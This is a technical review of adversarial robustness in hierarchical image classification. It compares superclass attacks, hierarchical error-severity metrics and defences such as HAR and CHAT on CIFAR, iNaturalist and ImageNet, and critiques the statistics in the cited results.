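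The targeted method's lead under the ordinary attack is based on the full test set of 10,000 images and is too large to be chance. Its deficit under the superclass attack is less certain, because a difference of 2.5 points between two tests of 1,000 images could be sampling error. But it is also behind by 2.9 to 3.8 points when the attack has 50, 100 or 200 steps, and by 4.4 points in a separate test with ℓ2 attacks. At the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the two methods are practically equal, at 43.50% and 43.30%. The reversal at 8/255 is probably real, and at the very least the targeted method's apparent advantage disappears.

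Under the ordinary attack, the network trained on targeted examples has only 17.19% fine accuracy, compared with 21.36% for standard adversarial training, but about 29% of its errors stay in the superclass, compared with 21%. It never trained on examples designed to turn an oak into a pine, so the ordinary attack could probably reach "pine" easily. The attack then ended inside the superclass more often, which made the network look more robust at the superclass level.

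The second reversal is much larger. Ma and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a hierarchical version,

$$L_{\text{hCE}} = -\log p_y - \log \sum_{i\in S(y)} p_i.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for the fine class $y$. The second penalises any probability outside the true superclass. Suppose the network gives an image of an oak probabilities of 0.30 for oak, 0.28 for pine and 0.42 for truck. The cross-entropy is 1.20, and the second term adds 0.54. If the 0.28 moves from pine to truck, the cross-entropy stays at 1.20, but the second term rises to 1.20. The hierarchical loss therefore differs between two predictions that have the same cross-entropy.

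Both networks trained on PGD examples, and each used its own loss to produce them. The table shows their superclass accuracy.

| Attack | Usual loss | Hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57% | 95.56% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 84.11% | 87.40% |
| Untargeted, hierarchical loss | 77.97% | 81.12% |
| Superclass | 77.44% | 22.34% |

The hierarchical loss is 3 to 4 points better in the first three rows and 55 points worse in the last. An evaluator who stopped at the third row could reasonably have recommended the hierarchical loss, because the attack in that row already takes the superclass into account.

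Ma and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The table suggests gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide for an attack without removing the adversarial examples. On the network with the usual loss, the untargeted hierarchical attack lowers superclass accuracy almost as much as the superclass attack does. On the other network, the untargeted attack lowers it by 14 points and the superclass attack by 73. The second network apparently learned to resist the particular attack it trained on, and targeted runs found the errors that this attack missed. There is only one network per loss, so the collapse could also come from a training run that went badly for some other reason. The result is strong evidence that such a loss should be tested with targeted attacks, but weaker evidence that the loss itself can't work.

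The choice of attack also has smaller effects on other comparisons. On the 25-class dataset, standard adversarial training is 1.1 points ahead of TRADES under the ordinary attack, which is within sampling error for 2,500 images. Under the superclass attack, TRADES is ahead by 5.8 points, which is more than sampling error would explain. When adversarially trained, the classifier with separate superclass and fine-class networks, described earlier, looks worse than a single network under the ordinary attack on all three datasets and better under the superclass attack, although on CIFAR-100 the improvement is too small to mean much.

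Surprisingly, fine accuracy under the ordinary attack is usually a better guide to superclass robustness than superclass accuracy under the same attack. The paper has seven comparisons between single networks with some form of adversarial training, including the ℓ2 test. Fine accuracy under the ordinary attack gives the same order as the superclass attack in all seven, while superclass accuracy under the ordinary attack gives the wrong order in three. Seven comparisons from one paper are too few for a general rule, and fine accuracy fails as a guide for the classifier with separate networks on CIFAR-10. Still, someone who can't run a superclass attack might do better to compare fine accuracy than superclass accuracy under the ordinary attack.

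### A repeat from 2026

The comparisons so far date from 2021 to 2023, and Dong and colleagues added one in 2026 using adversarially trained versions of CLIP. They ran AutoAttack separately against the fine-class descriptions and the superclass descriptions, then measured superclass accuracy on both sets of images. The baseline was trained only against attacks on fine classes.

| Model | No attack | Images made to fool fine classes | Images made to fool superclasses |
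|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.80% | 55.27% | 47.20% |
| Dong and colleagues' hierarchical model | 71.68% | 66.40% | 57.13% |

Evaluating with the fine-class attack overstates superclass robust accuracy by 8.1 points for the baseline and 9.3 for the hierarchical model. This attack lowers superclass accuracy less than half as much as the superclass attack does. The baseline's fine robust accuracy, 37.62%, is the lowest of its three scores, followed by superclass accuracy under the superclass attack and then superclass accuracy under the fine-class attack. The scores in the CIFAR-100 example are in the same order.

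However, the cause is slightly different for CLIP. It predicts the superclass separately, so the fine-class attack never acts on that prediction directly. The hierarchical model's figures also need some caution because of the odd fine accuracy noted earlier.

The two models rank the same under both attacks, with the hierarchical model 11.1 points ahead under the fine-class attack and 9.9 ahead under the superclass attack. The nine hierarchical variants that Dong and colleagues tested show some small reversals. One variant is last under the fine-class attack, with 63.26%, and fourth under the superclass attack, with 55.93%. But the differences between variants are mostly a point or two, and the paper gives no margins of error. The choice of attack seems to matter less for ranking when one model is clearly better, and more when the candidates are close or when one of them was trained against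 a particular attack.

No similar comparison appears to exist for the leading networks on RobustBench. The best CIFAR-100 network there has about twice the fine robust accuracy of the network Ma and colleagues trained adversarially, so the 13-point gap they found may not apply to it.

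## Measuring the severity of errors in deep taxonomies

Superclass robust accuracy scores each prediction as either correct or incorrect. If the true superclass is the plant kingdom, any plant species counts as correct, whether it belongs to the right genus or a distant branch of the plants, and any animal counts as incorrect. A deep taxonomy also allows a graded score, which measures how far each wrong label is from the true one.

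### Hierarchical distance and average mistake

The hierarchical distance between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest group in the tree that contains both. With $S_h(y)$ again the group around class $y$ at height $h$,

$$d(y,k) = \min\{h : k \in S_h(y)\}.$$

Take a small invented tree with eight fine classes:

| Height | Groups |
|---|---|
| 3 | living things |
| 2 | plants, animals |
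| 1 | trees, flowers, fish, birds |
| 0 | oak, pine, rose, tulip, trout, shark, robin, owl |

Oak is at distance 1 from pine, 2 from rose or tulip, and 3 from any animal. The average mistake is the mean distance over the misclassified images. If a classifier is given five images of oaks and predicts oak, oak, pine, rose and trout, its average mistake is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.

The measure comes from work on clean images. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) applied it to well-known ImageNet networks and found that accuracy had improved greatly over the years while the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed. Several papers had already used WordNet heights to grade mistakes soon after ImageNet appeared, but the organisers of the ImageNet competition dropped their hierarchical measure because it ranked the entries in the same order as simpler error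 rates. Jeanneret and colleagues later used the average mistake to grade errors under attack.

Hierarchical distance is closely related to superclass accuracy. A prediction at distance 2 is outside the true group at heights 0 and 1 and inside it at height 2, so the distance is the number of heights at which the prediction is wrong. Let $E_h$ be the share of images whose prediction is outside the true group at height $h$, and let $H$ be the height of the root. The mean distance over all images, with correct ones counted as 0, is

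$$D = E_0 + E_1 + \dots + E_{H-1},$$

and the average mistake is $D / E_0$. For the five oaks, the error rates are 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so $D$ is 1.2 and the average mistake is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. The average mistake thus adds up the superclass error rates at every level and divides the total by the fine error rate. The division causes some trouble, as the results below show.

### Three attacks that use the tree

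Jeanneret and colleagues designed three attacks for deep taxonomies. Each is ordinary PGD with a different loss and a height $h$ that the attacker chooses. $g_j$ denotes the score of class $j$, and $y$ denotes the true class.

The lower hierarchical attack (LHA) uses only the classes up to distance $h$:

$$L_{\text{LHA}@h} = -\log \frac{e^{g_y}}{\sum_{j:\,d(y,j)\le h} e^{g_j}}.$$

For an oak in the small tree, LHA@1 compares oak only with pine. The attack searches for mild errors and is useful mainly for comparison.

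The greater hierarchical attack (GHA) uses the true class and the classes from distance $h$ upward:

$$L_{\text{GHA}@h} = -\log \frac{e^{g_y}}{e^{g_y} + \sum_{j:\,d(y,j)\ge h} e^{g_j}}.$$

GHA@3 compares oak only with the four animals. GHA@1 includes every class and is therefore the same as ordinary PGD.

The node-based hierarchical attack (NHA) works on whole groups. It gives each group $b$ at height $h$ the highest score of any class in it, $M_b = \max_{i\in b} g_i$, and then raises the cross-entropy of the true group $a$:

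$$L_{\text{NHA}@h} = -\log \frac{e^{M_a}}{\sum_b e^{M_b}}.$$

GHA and NHA differ most once a similar class has overtaken the true one. Suppose that after a few steps an image of an oak has probabilities of 0.20 for oak, 0.55 for pine, 0.15 for rose and 0.10 for trout. GHA@2 leaves pine out of its loss, so it keeps lowering oak relative to rose and trout, even though pine is now the class keeping the prediction among the trees. It can easily end at "pine", an error of distance 1, although it was meant to produce errors of distance 2 or more. NHA@1 uses pine's score as the score for trees and lowers that score. This matches the condition in the earlier linear example, where a class outside the superclass has to beat every class inside it.

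### Results on iNaturalist-H

In the iNaturalist-H tree, genus is at height 1, family at 2, order at 3, class at 4, phylum at 5, kingdom at 6 and the root at 7. A wrong species is therefore between 1 and 7 levels away.

Jeanneret and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with free adversarial training, which reduces computation by using each gradient computation to update both the network and the attacked images. The perturbation budget during training was 4/255. On clean validation images, the network had 29.64% accuracy and an average mistake of 3.25. Fifty steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 11.07% but left the average mistake at 3.25. Doubling the number of steps changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

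PGD caused many more errors, even though the average distance of the errors stayed at 3.25. The attack changed only images that the network had classified correctly, so the average after the attack combines the 70.36% of images that were already misclassified with the 18.57% that PGD added. For the average to stay constant, the new errors must also have an average distance of about 3.25, which makes them about as severe as the existing ones. The mean distance over all images rose from 2.29 to 2.89.

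These errors are still much milder than random ones. The group sizes in Jeanneret and colleagues' supplement imply that a wrong species chosen at random would be about 5.5 levels away, if all species were equally common. As on CIFAR and ImageNet, ordinary attacks mostly change the prediction to a similar class.

The supplement also has results for every attack at every height. The table shows some of them for another network trained with the same method and budget but a larger step size. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and average mistake. An image is "flipped" if the network classified it correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

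| Attack | Fine accuracy | Average mistake | Average mistake, flipped images only | Mean distance, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | – | 2.20 |
| PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 3.2 | 2.81 |
| LHA@1 (genus) | 14.64% | 2.98 | 2.0 | 2.54 |
| LHA@6 (kingdom) | 12.25% | 3.17 | 3.0 | 2.78 |
| GHA@6 (other phyla) | 18.42% | 3.33 | 4.0 | 2.72 |
| NHA@1 (genus) | 15.12% | 3.38 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
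| NHA@3 (order) | 16.39% | 3.41 | 4.3 | 2.85 |
| NHA@6 (kingdom) | 23.12% | 3.36 | 4.6 | 2.58 |

LHA@1 compares the true species only with the others in its genus, about 13 on average, yet it causes 88% of the accuracy drop that PGD causes with all 1,009 wrong species. Most of PGD's effect on this dataset seems to come from very close relatives of the true species. LHA@5 and LHA@6 lower accuracy slightly more than PGD does. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that this is because distant classes contribute useless gradients, but the differences are 0.1 points or less, too small to matter in practice.

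NHA flips fewer images than PGD, but the resulting mistakes are more severe. Jeanneret and colleagues report that the average mistake among flipped images was 0.86 to 1.67 higher than under PGD, depending on the height. The values calculated for the network in the table are similar, from about 0.9 to 1.6. The published average mistake rises only from 3.20 to at most 3.41, because every row also includes the more than two thirds of test images that were misclassified before any attack.

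That dilution also explains why the average mistake under NHA stops getting more severe at about height 3 or 4, even though the flipped images keep moving further away. NHA@3 flips 15% of all images, while NHA@6 flips only 8%, so its more severe errors have less weight in the average.

Attacks change the predicted group less often at higher levels of the taxonomy because it is much harder to push an image out of a larger group. Two random species share an order about 4% of the time, but they share a taxonomic class more than a third of the time. When an attack on one of these large groups fails, the fine label often stays correct too, because the loss does not reward errors within the group.

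Fine accuracy is a poor measure of whether NHA reached its goal. NHA@6 tries to push the prediction into another kingdom, a distance of 7. The flipped images average a distance of only 4.6, so at most about 60% of them can have left their kingdom, even if all the others stayed in the right genus. Superclass robust accuracy at the height the attack targets would be more useful, but the paper's tables give only fine accuracy and the average mistake.

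### An AutoAttack version

Jeanneret and colleagues also built NHA@3 into AutoAttack. They chose height 3 as the best compromise between the number of flipped images and their severity, and didn't test other heights because AutoAttack is slow. These are the results for networks with free adversarial training, next to the PGD version of the same attack:

| Budget | NHA@3, accuracy | NHA@3, average mistake | AutoAttack version, accuracy | AutoAttack version, average mistake |
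|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 16.65% | 4.32 |
| 6/255 | 9.29% | 3.62 | 9.19% | 4.63 |
| 8/255 | 5.65% | 3.87 | 4.97% | 4.92 |

The average mistake is about one level higher with AutoAttack, but the two versions did not attack the same images. The AutoAttack version also changed images that the classifier had already assigned to the wrong species but the right order. At 4/255, this must account for part of the increase. If the clean results are those in the previous table, the attack flipped 14.75% of the images. If the earlier errors had stayed the same, the average mistake would have been only 3.88 even with all the flipped images at the maximum distance of 7.

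Attacking these extra images is reasonable because an attacker can still make the classifier's errors on them worse, and Kumano and colleagues' definition of a superclass adversarial example includes them. However, the higher averages are not evidence that AutoAttack finds much more severe errors than PGD on the same images.

### How extra mistakes can improve the average

The average distance of a classifier's mistakes can fall when it makes more of them. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) pointed this out for clean images in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong, each at a distance of 5, so its average is 5. A second classifier makes the same 10 mistakes and 30 more at a distance of 1. Its average is (50 + 30) / 40 = 2, even though it does no better on any image and does worse on 30.

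In general, let the first classifier make $m$ mistakes with a total distance of $d_h$, and let the second add $n$ mistakes with a total distance of $d_l$. Then

$$\frac{d_h + d_l}{m+n} \le \frac{d_h}{m} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac{d_l}{n} \le \frac{d_h}{m}.$$

If a network makes extra mistakes that are milder than its current average, the average severity falls. Karthik and colleagues found that this had happened with two training methods from Bertinetto and colleagues. At the settings that seemed to reduce severity most, the networks made many more mild mistakes and about as many severe ones as before.

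*Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) includes an extreme case in the results it collects for clean iNaturalist images. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had 70.86% accuracy and an average mistake of 2.23. A network trained with "soft labels", which spread some of the target probability over related classes, had 22.66% accuracy and an average mistake of 2.06. The second network is better by average mistake alone, even though it misclassifies more than three quarters of the images.

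Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging the distance over all images instead, which gives the quantity $D$ above. An extra mistake can then only raise the score, whatever its distance. The ordinary network scores 0.65 and the soft-label network 1.60.

The same flaw affects results under attack. In the iNaturalist-H table, LHA@1 lowers accuracy from 31.40% to 14.64%, but it also lowers the average mistake from 3.21 to 2.98, because the attack adds many errors with an average distance of about 2. The mean distance over all images rises from 2.20 to 2.54, which correctly shows the damage.

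The choice of average can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. NHA@6 has a higher average mistake than PGD (3.36 against 3.20) and sends its flipped images much further, but its mean distance over all images is lower (2.58 against 2.81) because it flips so few of them. On that measure, NHA@1 to NHA@3 score slightly higher than PGD, at 2.85 to 2.87. An attacker who wants severe errors on as many images as possible would therefore do better with NHA at a low height than at the kingdom level.

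The flaw does not change which defence ranks best in the comparisons Jeanneret and colleagues report, because their own training method, CHAT, has both higher accuracy and a lower average mistake.

Sani and Anand note that averaging over all images also has a weakness, because it favours networks with high fine accuracy and reflects too little of how severe the mistakes are. The two averages measure different things, and it is easy to report both. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, do so for CLIP on clean images. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, one way of describing the classes to CLIP gave slightly less severe mistakes on average than the standard way (2.42 compared with 2.45). But it also had lower accuracy (93.06% compared with 93.86%) and a higher mean distance over all images (0.17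 compared with 0.15).

### Comparing scores across trees

Sani and Anand's main objection, which applies to both averages, is that the distances depend on the tree's height, how many branches each group has and how uneven those branches are, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

Their own results for networks with cross-entropy training show the problem:

| Dataset | Levels in the tree | Fine accuracy | Average mistake |
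|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 3 | 79.57% | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 77.77% | 2.33 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 7 | 70.86% | 2.23 |

The three averages are close, but 2.09 is near the top of a scale that ends at 3, while 2.23 is in the lower part of one that ends at 7.

Dividing each score by the height of its tree would not solve this. In the FGVC-Aircraft tree, which covers 100 aircraft types, 13 classes have no other class closer than distance 3. Any mistake on one of these aircraft gets the maximum score, however similar the two aircraft look, so part of the average comes from the shape of the tree rather than the network. The iNaturalist-H tree has a smaller irregularity of the same kind, because two of its three kingdoms contain a single phylum and the possible distances for species in those kingdoms jump from 5 to 7. On ImageNet, the WordNet branches differ in length, so one level can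 mean a larger step for some classes than for others.

The number of classes added by a step up the tree also varies widely with height. Karthik and colleagues describe the distance as a logarithmic scale, because in a tree where every group splits in two, each extra level doubles the number of possible classes. In real trees the factor varies. On iNaturalist-H, the average genus has 14 species, the average family 18, the average order 30 and the average taxonomic class 112. Yet the step from genus to family counts the same as the step from order to class.

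Sani and Anand propose a score that avoids the scale problem. It compares a classifier's ranking of all the classes with the ranking that the tree implies, and gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible order. The score makes sense for search results, where people see several answers, but would help less with adversarial attacks, which usually aim to change the top label. If only the top label counts, the score equals fine accuracy and does not measure severity.

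The clearest way to report attack results is probably to give the superclass robust accuracy at each height alongside any average. Each accuracy is easy to interpret, for example as the share of images that stay in the right family, and adding up the corresponding error rates gives the mean distance. However, a fair test at each height requires an attack that targets that height.

### A perturbation budget weighted by class distance

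The measures so far score an error by the label the classifier wrongly predicts. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the change to the image. It does so because the usual norms can give the same size to changes with very different effects. Heavy blur can have a large norm without making a picture look like another class, while a change of the same size in another direction might turn it into a picture of another class.

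Their measure, projected displacement (PD), asks how far a change moves the image towards real images of other classes. For an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, take a set of training images $\tilde{x}$ from the other classes, 50 per class in their ImageNet experiments. With $u$ the direction from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, scaled to length 1, the weighted version (PD-W) is

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,W(y,c)\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2},$$

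where $c$ is the class of $\tilde{x}$ and $W(y,c)$ is a WordNet distance between 0 and 1. Setting every $W$ to 1 gives plain PD.

If a change moves a picture of an English foxhound 10% of the way towards a picture of an Irish wolfhound, plain PD for that direction is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If the WordNet distance between the two breeds were 0.2, PD-W would be 1.0. The same movement towards a fire truck, with a WordNet distance of 0.9, would give a PD-W of only 0.22. PD-W therefore allows much less movement towards similar classes. The classifier has to remain stable when an image moves some way towards a fire truck, but it is tested less strictly on telling one hound from another.

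Muthukumar and colleagues evaluated six robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and then reduced each perturbation until it also met the PD or PD-W limit. The best network had 25% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit alone, 32% with PD and 31% with PD-W. For all six networks, the PD and PD-W results differed by at most one percentage point.

Muthukumar and colleagues were surprised by this and took it as a sign that the networks cannot tell distant classes apart. The result is weak evidence for that, because the attack did not use PD-W while searching for a change. They acknowledge that an attack adapted to the measure would often give a lower and more accurate robust accuracy. The attack also seems to have missed some adversarial examples. At the same threshold, PD allows every change that PD-W allows, so true robust accuracy can't be lower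 under PD-W. Yet the reported figure is one point lower under PD-W for three of the six networks, though rounding could explain part of that.

PD-W also measures severity only indirectly. It uses the taxonomy to decide which changes the attacker may make, but counts any wrong label as a failure. If an allowed change shifts the predicted label from "English foxhound" to "Irish wolfhound", robust accuracy falls by as much as if the new label were "fire truck". One could both limit the change with PD-W and grade the new label by hierarchical distance.

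### The most and least similar class as targets

A third approach fixes the severity of the error in advance by choosing the target of the attack. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* targets the classes most and least similar to the true one, which should be the easiest and hardest targets, respectively.

The table below shows how often the attacks hit these targets, averaged over five attacks and three ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. The similarity comes from WordNet, CLIP or one of two language models that compare class names. The last two columns show a severity score, explained below, for the labels after the attack.

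| Source of similarity | Most similar target hit | Least similar target hit | Severity, most similar | Severity, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Similar targets were easier to hit, whichever source was used to judge similarity. The easiest targets were those chosen using WordNet and CLIP, and the hardest were also chosen using CLIP. PGD hit nearly every target, similar or not, so the gap between similar and dissimilar targets comes from the weaker attacks and is little evidence of how well a network resists severe errors.

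The severity score ranks the classes by their similarity to the true class in the network's own final-layer weights, without using a taxonomy, and records where the new label falls, from 0 for the correct label to 1 for the least similar class. Averaging over all images avoids the problem with extra mild mistakes, and the fixed range keeps the score from depending on the height of a tree. But each network has its own ranking, so the scores of two networks use different scales. The paper rejects network weights as a source of targets for much the same reason.

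The same score casts some doubt on WordNet's distant targets. A class chosen at random would score about 0.5. Even in the combination of attack and network with the highest severity, the WordNet targets scored only 0.49, and the CLIP targets scored 0.57. So in the networks' rankings, the class least similar according to WordNet is no further away than an average class. One reason may be that WordNet has many ties between distant classes, which make the choice among them arbitrary.

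The choice of target class should matter more for adversarially trained networks, because PGD can't always make them predict the target, but the experiments didn't include any such networks.

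## Training classifiers to keep the superclass under attack

Ordinary adversarial training protects the superclass to some extent, although it doesn't use the taxonomy. Training on targeted examples or with a hierarchical cross-entropy loss, the obvious ways to add the taxonomy, did worse than ordinary adversarial training under a superclass attack. Other defences change the classifier's architecture, the order in which it learns the classes, or how it represents them.

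### One network for the superclass and one for each group

The classifier described earlier, with separate superclass and fine-class networks, is the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network of Ma and colleagues. The superclass network trains on the whole dataset with superclass labels, and each fine-class network trains only on images from its own superclass. Each network is trained separately with adversarial training (or TRADES), so they can all train in parallel.

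To classify an image $x$, HAR multiplies the probabilities from the two kinds of network:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $z$ is a superclass and $y$ is a fine class in it. HAR predicts the fine class with the highest product.

Suppose the image shows an oak. The superclass network gives trees a probability of 0.55 and vehicles 0.35, and the other superclasses share the rest. The tree network gives oak 0.50 and pine 0.20, and the vehicle network gives bus 0.60. Multiplying each class's probability by that of its superclass gives 0.275 for oak, 0.11 for pine and 0.21 for bus, so HAR predicts "oak".

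Now suppose an attack leaves the superclass and tree networks unchanged but raises the vehicle network's probability for bus to 0.95. The product for bus becomes 0.33 and HAR predicts "bus", even though its superclass network still gives trees the highest probability. The design is weak here because the vehicle network was trained only on vehicles, and so was never trained to give uncertain predictions for trees. With five classes in each superclass, the most probable tree class has at least a fifth of the tree network's probability, while the most probable vehicle class can have almost all of the vehicle network's. The label is therefore guaranteed to stay a tree only if the superclass network gives trees more than five times the probability of any other superclass.

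HAR could avoid this by choosing the superclass first and then the best fine class inside it, so the fine-class networks would have no influence on the superclass. The classifiers that Heidarizadeh and colleagues attack choose in this order. Ma and colleagues report no results for this variant of HAR.

### Results under the superclass attack

The table compares the superclass accuracy of HAR with that of a single network trained by the same method, under the series of targeted attacks described earlier, at a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 rows use 200 steps per target.

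| Dataset | Training | Single network | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.00% | 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.76% | 81.23% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | Adversarial | 42.20% | 52.32% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | TRADES | 48.04% | 58.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 24.00% | 24.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.80% | 28.90% |

On the 25-class dataset, the gains are more than 10 points with either training method. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 7.5 points with adversarial training but only 1.5 with TRADES. Switching a single CIFAR-10 network from adversarial training to TRADES helps about as much as switching to HAR, and is much simpler.

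The gains on the full CIFAR-100 are not established. The test used 1,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy $p$ near 24% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{1000}} \approx 0.0135,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the samples are independent. (It could be smaller if both classifiers faced the same images.) The reported gains are 0.4 and 0.1 points, which is four images and one image.

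Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement on CIFAR-100 as significant. They also say that with TRADES, HAR's advantage grows as the attack gets stronger, from 0.8 points behind at 20 steps to 0.1 ahead at 200. With adversarial training, HAR's lead instead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.4. Both trends are probably noise. In a separate test with ℓ2 attacks, HAR leads by 0.7 points at 20 steps and 1.1 at 50, which is again less than one standard error.

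### What HAR costs

HAR makes more mistakes on clean images. These are the figures for adversarial training:

| Dataset | Fine accuracy, single network | Fine accuracy, HAR | Superclass accuracy, single network | Superclass accuracy, HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31% | 79.80% | 97.49% | 95.57% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | 61.96% | 57.48% | 86.08% | 89.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.62% | 48.53% | 69.81% | 66.23% |

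On CIFAR-100, HAR lowers clean fine accuracy by 10 points and may not improve superclass robustness. Adversarial training doesn't seem to cause the drop, because HAR still loses almost 10 points without it (73.21% to 63.49%). The cause could be that HAR's component networks are much smaller than the single network, or that each fine-class network is trained on only a twentieth of the images.

HAR improves clean superclass accuracy only on the 25-class dataset, perhaps because a dedicated superclass network helps more when the superclasses are so distinct.

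HAR also needs a lot of networks. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses, so it takes 21. Ma and colleagues wanted to rule out the explanation that HAR wins because it is bigger, so they built it from ResNet10 networks with 4.9 million parameters each. They write that the single network has more parameters than HAR on both CIFAR-10 and the 25-class dataset. Their own figures support this only for CIFAR-10:

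| Dataset | Single network | HAR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 million | 3 × 4.9 = 14.7 million |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | 25.6 million | 6 × 4.9 = 29.4 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 million | 21 × 4.9 = 102.9 million |

HAR has 15% more parameters than the single network on the 25-class dataset and four times as many on CIFAR-100. Having 15% more parameters is unlikely to account for a 10-point gain, but the claim is wrong for the dataset with the best results.

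### Whether the attack on HAR was strong enough

HAR networks without adversarial training are useful for checking an attack, because a good attack should reduce their superclass accuracy to zero. In the CIFAR-100 comparison described earlier, attacking the superclass network alone did this in 20 steps, but attacking the whole classifier left accuracy at 3.3% after 200 steps.

With adversarial training, the attack on the whole classifier was stronger, so neither attack is reliably better. The fair score counts an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

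Ma and colleagues report the two attacks separately, so nobody can compute this combined score from their paper. It could easily change the CIFAR-100 result. Out of 1,000 images, 244 survived the 200-step attack on the adversarially trained HAR classifier, compared with 240 for the single network. If the attack on the superclass network breaks just five of those 244, HAR falls behind. With TRADES, two images would be enough. (The single network deserves a second attack too, such as one run against the whole superclass, and its score might also fall.)

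The larger gains on the other datasets could shrink more under a second attack without disappearing, but Ma and colleagues report the attack on the superclass network only for CIFAR-100. On the 25-class dataset, the HAR network without a defence had 3.71% fine accuracy under ordinary PGD, compared with 0% for a single network. Its superclass accuracy under the superclass attack was 0.11%, so its true fine robust accuracy can't be higher than that, and ordinary PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.6% of the images. HAR's structure seems to make attacks on the whole classifier less effective. Attacking the superclass network would take little compute, because there are only four wrong targets on this dataset and one on CIFAR-10.

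### Whether a superclass network should learn from superclass labels

HAR's superclass network never sees a fine label. Two other studies suggest that this wastes information, even when only the superclass matters.

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes the alternative of training a network on fine labels and adding up the probabilities in each group at test time. A network that has to tell dogs from cats must learn more specific features than one that only has to tell animals from vehicles. Experiments on standard datasets indicate that these features also help the network separate the broad groups better.

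*Feature Averaging* (2024) trained ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using either all ten labels or two groups of five. For digits, the groups were odd and even numbers. To get a two-way answer from a ten-class network, the paper added up the scores of one group and subtracted those of the other. Under PGD with several ℓ2 budgets, the networks trained on ten labels were more robust on the two-way task. Any error on this task puts the image in the wrong group, so the PGD test works as a superclass attack.

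More fine labels can apparently help even when the groups have no visual basis, since odd digits don't look alike. It is unclear whether the same holds for HAR, whose superclass network also goes through adversarial training. Replacing that network with one of the same size trained on fine labels would settle the question.

### CHAT, a curriculum from the top of the tree

Jeanneret and colleagues keep a single network and use the taxonomy to decide what it learns first. Their method is called Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT). On iNaturalist-H it works as follows:

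1. Adversarially train the network to tell the three kingdoms apart.
2. Replace the last layer with a larger one that has an output for each of the four phyla.
3. Copy each kingdom's weights to all the phyla in it, so that the network starts with what it knew about the kingdom.
4. Adversarially train the whole network on the phyla.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for classes, orders, families, genera and species.

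Right after copying, all the children of a group have the same score. The network recognises the group as well as before but can't yet tell the children apart, so the next round of training has to separate them.

Of the 200,000 training steps, 2% each go to kingdoms, phyla and classes, 9% to orders, 10% each to families and genera, and the last 65% to species. The species stage is ordinary adversarial training on fine labels, so the taxonomy affects only its starting point. The finished network is the same size as one trained without CHAT and runs just as fast.

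An ablation on the validation images, with free adversarial training at 4/255, tests the parts of the method separately:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average mistake, clean | Accuracy under PGD | Average mistake under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 29.64% | 3.25 | 11.07% | 3.25 |
| Curriculum, new random weights at each level | 34.02% | 3.04 | 11.90% | 3.05 |
| Curriculum with copied weights (CHAT) | 34.11% | 2.98 | 12.15% | 3.01 |
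| CHAT with equal time for every level | 26.39% | 2.97 | 10.52% | 3.04 |

Most of the gain under PGD comes from the order of training. The curriculum alone adds 0.83 points, and copying the weights adds another 0.25. With 42,140 validation images, the standard error of a difference between two of these accuracies is about 0.2 points, so the benefit of copying is doubtful. The schedule matters more, because a network that spends equal time on every level has too little left to learn the species and ends up less accurate than one trained without a curriculum.

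Jeanneret and colleagues then compared the best networks with and without CHAT under their three hierarchical attacks, on the test images. The figures are averages over heights and budgets:

| Attack | Gain in fine accuracy | Reduction in average mistake |
|---|---|---|
| LHA | 1.45 points | 0.18 |
| GHA | 1.72 points | 0.16 |
| NHA | 1.91 points | 0.16 |

The abstract gives an average accuracy gain of 1.85 points, but the mean of these three figures is 1.69. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

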